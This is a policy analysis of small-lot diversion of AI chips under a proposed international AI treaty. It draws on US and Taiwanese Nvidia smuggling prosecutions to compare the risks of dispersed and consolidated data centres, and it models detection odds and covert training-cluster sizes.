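# Small-lot diversion of AI chips from many small sites: what the Nvidia smuggling cases show

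## Supervised AI chip sites, few and large or many and small

Small-lot diversion is the removal of AI chips from their declared owner or location, a few servers at a time, for a use that the rules forbid. It is a problem for proposed international agreements to limit the training of AI models, most of which depend on governments knowing where the chips are. The chips could be kept in a few very large buildings or in many small ones, and one arrangement may be easier to steal from than the other. No such agreement is in force, so the closest thing to a test is the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China in breach of US export controls.

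### Chips, servers and racks

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. AI computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100. One "H100-equivalent" is the computing power of one H100, whatever chip supplies it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the cost of 16 H100s in 2025 as about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a price of $40,000 each.

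AI chips are almost always sold in servers, typically eight to a machine, so the chips in one H100 server are worth roughly $250,000 to $320,000. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and stands about 36 centimetres high, so two people with a lifting trolley can get it into a van. Servers sit in racks, which are steel cabinets about two metres tall. Because each H100 server draws around ten kilowatts, many data centres put only a few in each rack. In some newer designs, the whole rack is a single machine, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips in one cabinet and weighs more than a tonne.

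Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, and limits on training usually cap the FLOP that go into one model. Inspectors can't count FLOP just by visiting a site. Training needs algorithms, data and chips, and of these only chips are physical objects that a guard can watch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes from this that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

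Chips are also very hard to make in secret. The vast majority are Nvidia designs, according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because a covert data centre may be hard to detect and partly because newer training methods let several distant data centres work as one.

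### The consolidation proposal

The same website has a draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and the paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains another version. In the paper's version, a coalition led by the United States and China prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly less than the compute used to train near-frontier models in mid-2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

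Article V of the draft deals with where the chips may be. Its unit is the "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, in one place or joined by fast links. Two eight-chip H100 servers in the same building are exactly at the limit, and a third would exceed it. Chips have since become faster. Nvidia's later B200 runs at a little over twice the speed of an H100, so a single eight-chip B200 server exceeds the limit.

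Under the draft, every covered cluster must be moved into a declared facility within 120 days. Each state must also submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body. Broken chips count as working ones until that body certifies their destruction, so a state can't account for a missing server just by saying it broke. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. It also bars states from keeping chips in "so many different locations that it is infeasible to monitor all locations", though it doesn't set a maximum number, and it lets the technical body order further consolidation.

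Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into somebody else's building and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

The figure of 16 chips comes from a calculation of training time. An H100 performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the low-precision format that suits training, so 16 of them running at half their top speed manage about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate, someone with 16 unsupervised chips could reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which training should be monitored, in 7.3 days. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup>, the level at which the treaty prohibits training, would be very slow, taking two years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold might have to fall to eight chips.

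They would set it even lower if they thought anyone could enforce that. In their judgement, finding a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy, and finding one with 10,000 is probably also fairly easy. With 1,000 chips the answer is unclear, and below 100 the search "may start to become quite difficult". These judgements are not based on an experiment, but they fit what is known about how people find data centres, largely by their buildings and power supply. Public researchers presumably see much less than intelligence agencies do. The research group Epoch AI maps data centres from satellite images and other open records. Its map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

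That scale concerns undeclared sites. Inspectors already have a small declared site's address and a list of its serial numbers, so the difficulty of finding hidden clusters has no direct bearing on how easily someone could remove a server from it. The scale matters after chips are removed, because whoever takes them needs somewhere to run them, and a small undeclared site is hard to find.

Scher and colleagues want the chips kept together mainly so that inspectors can confirm that the chips are present and what they are doing, and so that other states can watch the sites and disable them if the owner abandons the agreement. They concede that consolidation might be unnecessary if chips could be monitored securely from a distance, but current chips are not secure enough for that. They expect the technology to take another two to five years to develop, with more time needed to build or refit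 the chips.

### The case for dispersal

No published work appears to advocate deliberately keeping supervised AI chips at many small sites. Writers on the verification of AI agreements either want consolidation or take the existing spread of data centres as given. The option is still worth considering, because a very large site is a ready-made training cluster.

The largest single AI data centre held about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the record has been doubling every seven months. On the same assumptions that have 16 chips taking two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a site of that size would take under an hour, and a site with 128 H100s would take three months. If a government expelled the inspectors, or an armed group seized the building, a small site would give them very little computing power. They would first have to collect chips from hundreds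 of other sites, and other governments would have a fair chance of noticing the lorries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that already has chips could break out of the agreement quickly. They propose to address this through verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement, including by disabling a site if necessary.

A government may well dislike that answer when the site is its own. Consolidated chips are easier to disable, which helps the enforcers but gives a nervous state a reason to refuse to sign. Dispersal would suit such a state better. It would also mean less moving and building for owners, and the US government would owe less of the compensation that its constitution requires when it takes private property.

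Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together over a network. Keeping the sites apart therefore achieves little without a limit on the data that can flow between them. They describe putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to its users but not the constant exchange of data that training requires.

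But the same limit would work inside one large hall, so an agreement could require small clusters without requiring small sites. That arrangement would not protect against seizure, because whoever controls the hall can rewire it. The best argument for dispersal therefore concerns open defiance. Small-lot diversion is covert, and the arguments for dispersal offer no obvious help against it, while each additional site is another place where somebody has to go and count the chips.

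### Who would take the chips

The choice between a few large sites and many small ones depends a good deal on who is taking the chips. An insider, such as a technician or a guard, has to deceive an employer who wants the servers back and will probably help the inspectors look for them.

The site's operator is in a much better position because it keeps the inventory, runs the cameras and meets the inspectors. It can report a server as broken, or fill the empty slot with a dummy server, a non-working replica.

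The host state has authority over both and can give orders to every operator in its territory, delay an inspection, and keep the police from investigating. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study chips with a built-in, tamper-resistant processor that can provide evidence of how the chips are used. Even with such chips, they list diversion from a legitimate data centre to a secret one among the attacks to guard against, and they note that governments may be able to influence the companies under their jurisdiction. They want a chip registry backed by random on-site inspections. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that consolidation may give too little assurance if a country sets out to undermine its own programme.

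A host state could also leave chips out of the opening register, and then it would not need to divert any. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman raises this kind of objection to Plan A, a different scheme that seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. He points out that the parties would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations. Neither consolidating nor dispersing sites solves this problem, so the comparison between them applies only to chips that inspectors have already recorded.

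Holding a given stock of those chips at many small sites, instead of a few large ones, might make it easier to remove them unnoticed a few servers at a time. Whether it does depends partly on how many servers a covert cluster needs and how likely inspectors are to miss that many, both of which can be calculated. It also depends on how people behave when a small box is worth a quarter of a million dollars, and the smuggling cases are the best evidence available on that. They need careful handling because most of the smuggled chips were never at a supervised site, and most of the smugglers wanted money, whereas Scher and Thiergart expect the main violators of an AI agreement to be well-resourced states.

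### US export controls

The rules that the smugglers broke have changed often. An export control forbids a seller to ship certain goods abroad without a government licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on AI chips. BIS issued the first broad set, directed at China, on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023 sellers have also needed a licence to supply companies with headquarters in China wherever those companies operate, a requirement that BIS restated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Aarne and Petrie judge that the 2023 revision covered the relevant chips well enough for widespread smuggling to replace legal workarounds. A worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule,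 followed in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China, moving from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, sets out the conditions. BIS then tightened the controls again with a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the rule also covers chips for data centres anywhere that rent out significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS said it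 added the five countries because of the risk of diversion, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule came out after press reports that the agency had knowingly ignored smuggling.

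## How many small removals add up to a covert training cluster

The number of servers in a covert cluster depends on how large a model the thief wants to train, how fast the chips are and how long the thief can wait. On the half-speed assumption of Scher and colleagues, an H100 manages about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. From that,

chips needed = training operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

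One H100 performs about 1.56 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 180 days (about 15.6 million seconds). A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft treaty's upper limit, would take about 64 chips, or eight servers, over that time. A run ten times larger would take about 640 chips, or half as many if it lasted 360 days.

| Size of training run | H100s (servers) for 30 days | H100s (servers) for 180 days | H100s (servers) for 2 years |
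|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 386 (48) | 64 (8) | 16 (2) |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,858 (482) | 643 (80) | 159 (20) |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 38,580 (4,823) | 6,430 (804) | 1,585 (198) |

Six months is a reasonable middle case for the length of a covert training run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months in today's market. Chips, methods and budgets grow so quickly that a longer run would lose to one started later with better equipment. Under a treaty that slowed all three, the limit would rise to about two years. Someone willing to train for that long could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with only two servers, which the draft lets anyone keep unsupervised, so they wouldn't need to steal any chips. But a longer run also gives informants and inspectors more time to find the cluster.

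These are minimum figures. They assume the chips run at half of top speed, which Scher and colleagues themselves call optimistic. At a quarter of top speed, every number in the table would double. A real project would also need chips for trial runs and spares to replace failures.

Newer chips reduce the number needed. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has a top speed of 162 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit format, according to Rahman, against 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> for one H100. One rack is worth about 164 H100s and could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 71 days. With chips of the same speed in eight-chip servers, the number of servers needed over 180 days falls from 8, 80 and 804 to about 4, 35 and 353. Whether this makes theft easier depends on how the chips are packaged, because a whole rack is harder to carry off than a single server.

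### Which training limit matters

The number of removals needed varies a hundredfold with the size of the training run, and people disagree about which size is dangerous. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties on developers who exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither law bans training above its threshold, but the draft treaty would ban it above a much lower limit.

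*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the drafters' reasons for a low limit. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a dangerous AI, and the drafters see that as a reason to stop early. They also expect a treaty to take a year or two to come into force. Meanwhile, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, and the drafters think the recent trend is faster. They concede that a higher limit would be easier to police, since 100,000 chips doing a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips doing a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run, but they gave this little weight.

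How easily a limit can be policed should count for more when the concern is small-lot diversion. If the limit is lowered from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>, a thief needs only eight servers to exceed it, rather than 804.

One reader of the draft objected that its 16-chip allowance was too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had not caused a catastrophe, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match them. The reader suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would need around 50 years even with methods ten times better. The drafters answered that most of the disagreement is about whether the limit should be 10<sup>24</sup> or 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the arithmetic supports them. It takes almost exactly 64 H100s to reach 10<sup>24</sup> in 180 days, so if that is the right limit, the larger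 allowance would let anyone break the treaty within six months using chips they already own. If the right limit is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a thief needs about 4,000 H100 servers to reach it in the same time, and small-lot diversion is a minor problem.

Recent figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, make the higher limits harder to defend. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, according to EconoTimes (*David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss some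 strong models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that safety rules for large developers start at 10<sup>25</sup>.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may well have taken more computing power. Nesov guesses that matching Claude Fable 5.0, one of those stronger models, would take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations even with the better methods that became available in 2026.

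If that is roughly right, someone copying a leading 2026 model would need around 800 H100 servers for six months, or about 350 newer ones. They would also need the training methods, which the labs mostly keep secret. But with methods improving threefold each year, the same ability would take only 10<sup>24</sup> operations after just over four years, and eight H100 servers would be enough. The draft treaty would restrict research into training methods to prevent this. Those restrictions might hold for a while, but the drafters want an agreement that could last for decades. It would be unwise to design inspections that only detect the loss of around 800 servers, because eight might eventually be enough.

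The draft also sets a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations on further training of models that existed before the agreement. A single H100 server could exceed that in 145 days, if the model fits in its memory. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep unsupervised would exceed it in 72 days, so nobody would have to steal a server. Guarding the declared sites does nothing to enforce this limit, however many sites there are.

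### The odds of going unnoticed

Suppose a thief takes one server at a time, and inspectors notice each removal independently with probability p. The chance that they miss all k removals is then (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

| Chance of noticing each removal | 8 servers all unnoticed | 80 servers all unnoticed | 804 servers all unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% | 45% |
| 1% | 92% | 45% | 0.03% |
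| 5% | 66% | 1.7% | practically zero |
| 10% | 43% | 0.02% | practically zero |

Inspectors who notice only 1 in 100 removals have little chance of catching a thief who needs eight servers, but they will almost certainly notice at least one removal by a thief who needs 804. For an even chance of noticing at least one, p, the chance of noticing any given removal, must be 8.3% if the thief wants eight servers, 0.9% for 80, and 0.09% for 804. Inspectors also have to notice before the training run ends.

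Taking several servers at once helps the thief only if inspectors aren't much more likely to notice a bigger gap in the racks. Taking 804 servers eight at a time requires 101 removals. If inspectors have a 1% chance of noticing each removal, whatever its size, the thief's chance of taking all the servers unnoticed is 36%, compared with 0.03% when taking them one at a time. If each missing server separately adds a 1% chance of being noticed, the number taken at once makes no difference.

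Stealing in small lots is also slow. A thief who takes one server a week has eight after two months and 80 after about a year and a half, but needs more than 15 years to collect 804. Anyone who wants to train at 10<sup>26</sup> has to steal in large lots or have many people stealing at once, and both are likely to raise the chance of being caught.

The number of sites doesn't appear in the formula, so spreading 804 removals over 400 buildings instead of four matters only if it changes p or how much the outcome of one removal depends on the others.

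That dependence is the weakest part of the calculation. The formula treats one discovery as the end of the whole scheme, which is right if a single empty slot sets off a full recount and investigators then recover everything the thief has taken, but they may not recover it. With p at 1%, a thief who stops after the first discovery will already have taken 99 servers on average, more than enough for 10<sup>25</sup>. If the thief loses only the server involved in each discovery, a 1% loss rate is trivial, because about 812 attempts will yield 804 servers. The same detection rate can therefore stop a large scheme or barely hinder it, depending on what investigators do after the first discovery.

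Removals can also succeed or fail together. For example, a site's operator might forge the inventory, with a 1% chance that the forgery fails and inspectors discover every removal, and a 99% chance that it holds and they discover none. The chance of detecting any given removal is still 1%, but the operator's chance of getting away with all 804 is now 99%, rather than the 0.03% the formula gave. Real cases will usually fall between these two. If there is a 20% chance that one deception hides every removal, the thief has at least a 20% chance of success, no matter how many servers the plan requires.

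The formula best fits a gang that steals from unconnected companies and has to fool each of them separately, and it is a poor fit when a site's own operator diverts the chips. Dispersal might help against outsiders and dishonest employees if the sites have different owners and guards. It helps much less against a host state, which can order every operator in the country to tell the same lie.

### Whether the chips have to be in one place

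Stolen servers are easier to find when more of them run in one place. At around ten kilowatts per server before cooling, eight H100 servers (64 chips) draw about 80 kilowatts, 80 servers (640 chips) draw 800 kilowatts, and 804 servers (about 6,400 chips) draw eight megawatts. On Scher and colleagues' rough scale of how hard data centres are to find, the smallest of these clusters is in the difficult range and the middle one is in the uncertain range. The largest is close to the size that they think intelligence agencies can probably locate. A thief aiming for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and perhaps for 10<sup>25</sup>, could therefore put all the servers in one building, but one aiming for 10<sup>26</sup> has a good reason to spread them across separate sites.

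In newer training methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a while before the groups combine their results, so they don't need the usual constant exchange of data. Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated networks of small groups, each within the 16-chip limit, joined by internet connections like those a household might have. Within two years, these networks could exceed every limit in existing or proposed rules. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, $31 million for 10<sup>25</sup> and $3.8 billion for 10<sup>26</sup>.

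At 10<sup>25</sup>, scattering the chips costs about three times as much as keeping them together. At 10<sup>26</sup>, the chips-needed formula and Rahman's hardware prices imply that one ordinary cluster could do the job in two years for something like $80 million to $100 million, so scattering costs about forty times as much. The small groups waste most of their capacity, and a thief would have to steal tens of thousands of chips to make up for it. Scattering therefore adds the most cost at the scale where it would be most useful to the thief.

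This isn't a firm barrier. The penalty shrinks with larger groups, and a thief's only reason to follow the 16-chip rule is that groups within it look lawful. The estimate for 10<sup>26</sup> is the least certain. The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about half of the draft treaty's limit, and Rahman extrapolates the losses from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. Better methods could reduce the penalty.

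MIRI changed the draft treaty in response to this work. The original definition of a covered cluster counted only computing speed, so it left out groups of fairly slow chips with a lot of memory, which determines how large a model a group can hold. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) describes the amendment, which added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The limit was aimed at people who assemble unregistered chips into groups that are each too small to report. Chips stolen from a supervised site are illegal to hold in any quantity, so for a thief the limit mainly restricts which groups of stolen chips can pass as someone's lawful small cluster.

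Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic probably won't reveal such a network, because the groups exchange too little data to stand out and can disguise what they do send. MIRI has more confidence in people and records. Technicians have to set up and maintain every site, and any of them could report it in return for protection and a reward. Large purchases leave financial records. Inspectors who search one site may also find evidence that connects it to the others, so finding one site could expose the whole network.

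Repairs would add to the exposure. Rahman cites Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s, in which the company recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, a network of 6,400 chips would have about three failures a day. In an ordinary data centre, a technician can walk to the failed hardware, but in a scattered network somebody may have to drive to a different building each day.

MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. This is persuasive for the network of tens of thousands of sites that MIRI has in mind, but much less so for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Such a run needs only a few sites and very few people, and 64 chips would have a hardware failure about once a month.

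A registry that tracks chips from owner to owner is among the most effective countermeasures Rahman considers, because a scattered network needs more chips than a single cluster, so its operator has more chips to hide. If most chips could also report their location, a large batch that stopped reporting would alert the authorities. Rahman expects that an evader would need to make chips in secret or smuggle them on a large scale to get around such a registry.

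## Where chips left the legal supply chain in the smuggling cases

People have smuggled AI chips past US export controls on a large scale, and prosecutors have described in court how some of them allegedly did it. The cases differ in how far the chips had moved through the legal supply chain before they left it.

Nvidia normally sells its chips to a server maker such as Super Micro, Lenovo or Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The server maker builds them into machines, which it sells to a reseller or directly to the company that will run them, known in export law as the end user. For restricted chips, the seller usually wants the buyer to name the end user and promise that the machines aren't going to China. A freight company then carries the servers to a warehouse and on to a data centre, where technicians install them. Inspectors at a supervised site would be guarding chips that had already been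 through all these steps.

In the US prosecutions below, the chips left the legal supply chain while they were still in boxes, usually because somebody had lied about who would use them. Nobody is accused of taking servers out of a working data centre.

| Case | Where the chips left the declared path | Quantity | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Kelly and English | They didn't: the sales fell through | 750 servers ordered, then 500 more | Allegations (March 2026) |
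| Taiwanese indictment | At the selling end, with staff of the suppliers among the accused | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China | Allegations (August 2026) |
| Lui | After a California reseller shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore | Over $300 million of servers | Allegations (October 2026) |
| Tampa | At a front company in Florida | 400 A100 chips | Allegations (November 2025) |
| Houston | At a shell company in Texas and warehouses around New York | About 7,000 chips agreed, about 1,800 delivered | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
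| Super Micro | At the declared buyer in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted in three weeks | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* lists 14 defendants across five US prosecutions. The cases have led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, and some of the allegations may still fail.

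The table leaves out the very large Megaspeed case because it rests on press reports. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, allegedly imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres hold. It is unclear whether anyone ever installed the extra chips.

### At the seller

Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy more than a thousand servers but received none. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* dates the start of the conspiracy to about May 2023. That October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company in the name of a firm in Thailand, 600 of which contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers weren't going to China, and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million towards the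 order.

The plan began to fail during the seller's compliance review, when English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on an email. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai firm on the list. In February the chip's manufacturer tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't, and the sale lapsed. That April, English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai firm, but that sale also failed. Prosecutors also have text messages in which Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message to possible partners.

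This is the clearest example in these cases of checks at the point of sale working before any hardware moved. It offers little reassurance, though, because the smugglers were clumsy. English included people on the email who made the seller suspicious.

Those checks depend on the seller's staff being honest. In Taiwan, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people on 24 August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a recent top-end chip. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, the accused include Super Micro employees, and prosecutors regard a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, as the "central figure". This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered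 China.

At eight chips each, 74 servers hold 592 chips, a small number by the standards of commercial AI. But the B300 is about as fast as the newer chips in the earlier calculation, where 35 servers were enough to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in six months. If the allegation is true, the scheme delivered about twice that many servers.

### Resellers and front companies

On 1 October 2026, FBI agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers to China. It also quotes an FBI official who alleges that Lui sold them to the Chinese government.

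According to the indictment described in the local news report *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), Earthmade allegedly bought servers from US manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 and told the manufacturers that the end users were in places that needed no licence. It shipped the servers to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, where somebody sent them on. Two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

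Prosecutors allege that in January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that they contained chips that couldn't go to China without a licence. Two months later, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian official to say that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. At that price, the full $300 million would have bought about 1,070 servers.

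Kovar (2026) notes in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that prosecutors haven't said who made the servers. A reseller is useful to a smuggler because it stands between the manufacturer and the foreign buyer, so the manufacturer may know only what the reseller tells it.

In Tampa, Florida, the middleman was Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) that two of the four defendants controlled it and used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips. A third, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through an electronics company in Alabama. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the group sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China in two exports through Malaysia and Thailand.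 Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The operation was small, with prosecutors tracing $3.89 million from China.

### Warehouses inside the United States

The Houston case is the best documented, partly because its main buyer, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The department also reports that Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

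The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, reconstructed the purchases from Hsu's plea agreement and other court papers. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo. They came on baseboards, the circuit boards that hold up to eight chips and form the core of an AI server. The first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, so the sale appeared to be domestic. The next month, a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and drove them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. The buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

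Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user for the next order. He ordered 300 baseboards, holding 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, for $55.6 million. Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three transactions. The first was for 32 boards, which BIS agents detained in Atlanta in February 2025. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo knew about the scheme, and the company says Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

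Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn statement by a BIS agent, alleges that Fanyue Gong hired people known as "engineers" to visit the warehouses and cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't appear to exist. The complaint's claims against Gong remain allegations. It says he assigned the work through a 20-to-30-person group chat whose title translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Afterwards a shipping company declared goods with matching descriptions as adapters that needed no licence, and sent them to an air freight facility near Toronto. The named exporter was a Colorado company whose address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it.

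O'Neill also reports that the group relabelled 60 baseboards in one day in late April 2025 and expected another 26 the following week. A shipment to Hong Kong that March contained 23 "adapter groups", which the agents believe were Nvidia products. Some of the goods came from sources other than Hsu. Agents found shipping papers from a retailer in Massachusetts and an invoice for 100 H200s that named an Australian company as the buyer. The warehouses were therefore pooling chips from several sellers, each of whom might have seen only a moderate order.

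Gong and Benlin Yuan had pleaded not guilty by early 2026. Prosecutors accuse Yuan, the head of an IT services company in Virginia, of organising people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm.

Only about a quarter of the chips that Hsu agreed to buy seem to have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which collects smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations, cites the plea deal for a figure of 1,776 chips believed to have arrived, the equivalent of 222 full baseboards.

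Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like this are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or a million chips that frontier development needs. That may be true of the leading companies, which need chips for much more than one training run, but 7,000 chips is a lot for an agreement that limits single runs. On the half-speed assumption, 7,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five and a half months, and even the 1,776 that probably arrived would reach 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two. Nvidia says that data centres built from smuggled parts are impractical, and that it doesn't support or repair restricted products. The lack of support would make such a run harder, but it might not stop a determined buyer, since the people in these cases were willing to pay tens of millions of dollars for chips without a warranty.

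### The declared buyer in the Super Micro case

In the largest prosecution, the servers got as far as the company that was supposed to use them. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The scheme began around October 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

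The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States, and Super Micro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to Company-1. There, a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives used false documents they had prepared together to persuade Super Micro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user. Later, the group allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors.

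Company-1 was a pass-through company, and two senior people at the manufacturer, Super Micro, were allegedly telling it what to buy. Super Micro's compliance team was dealing with colleagues who knew what it would ask, unlike Lenovo's staff in the Houston case, who had to judge a stranger's story.

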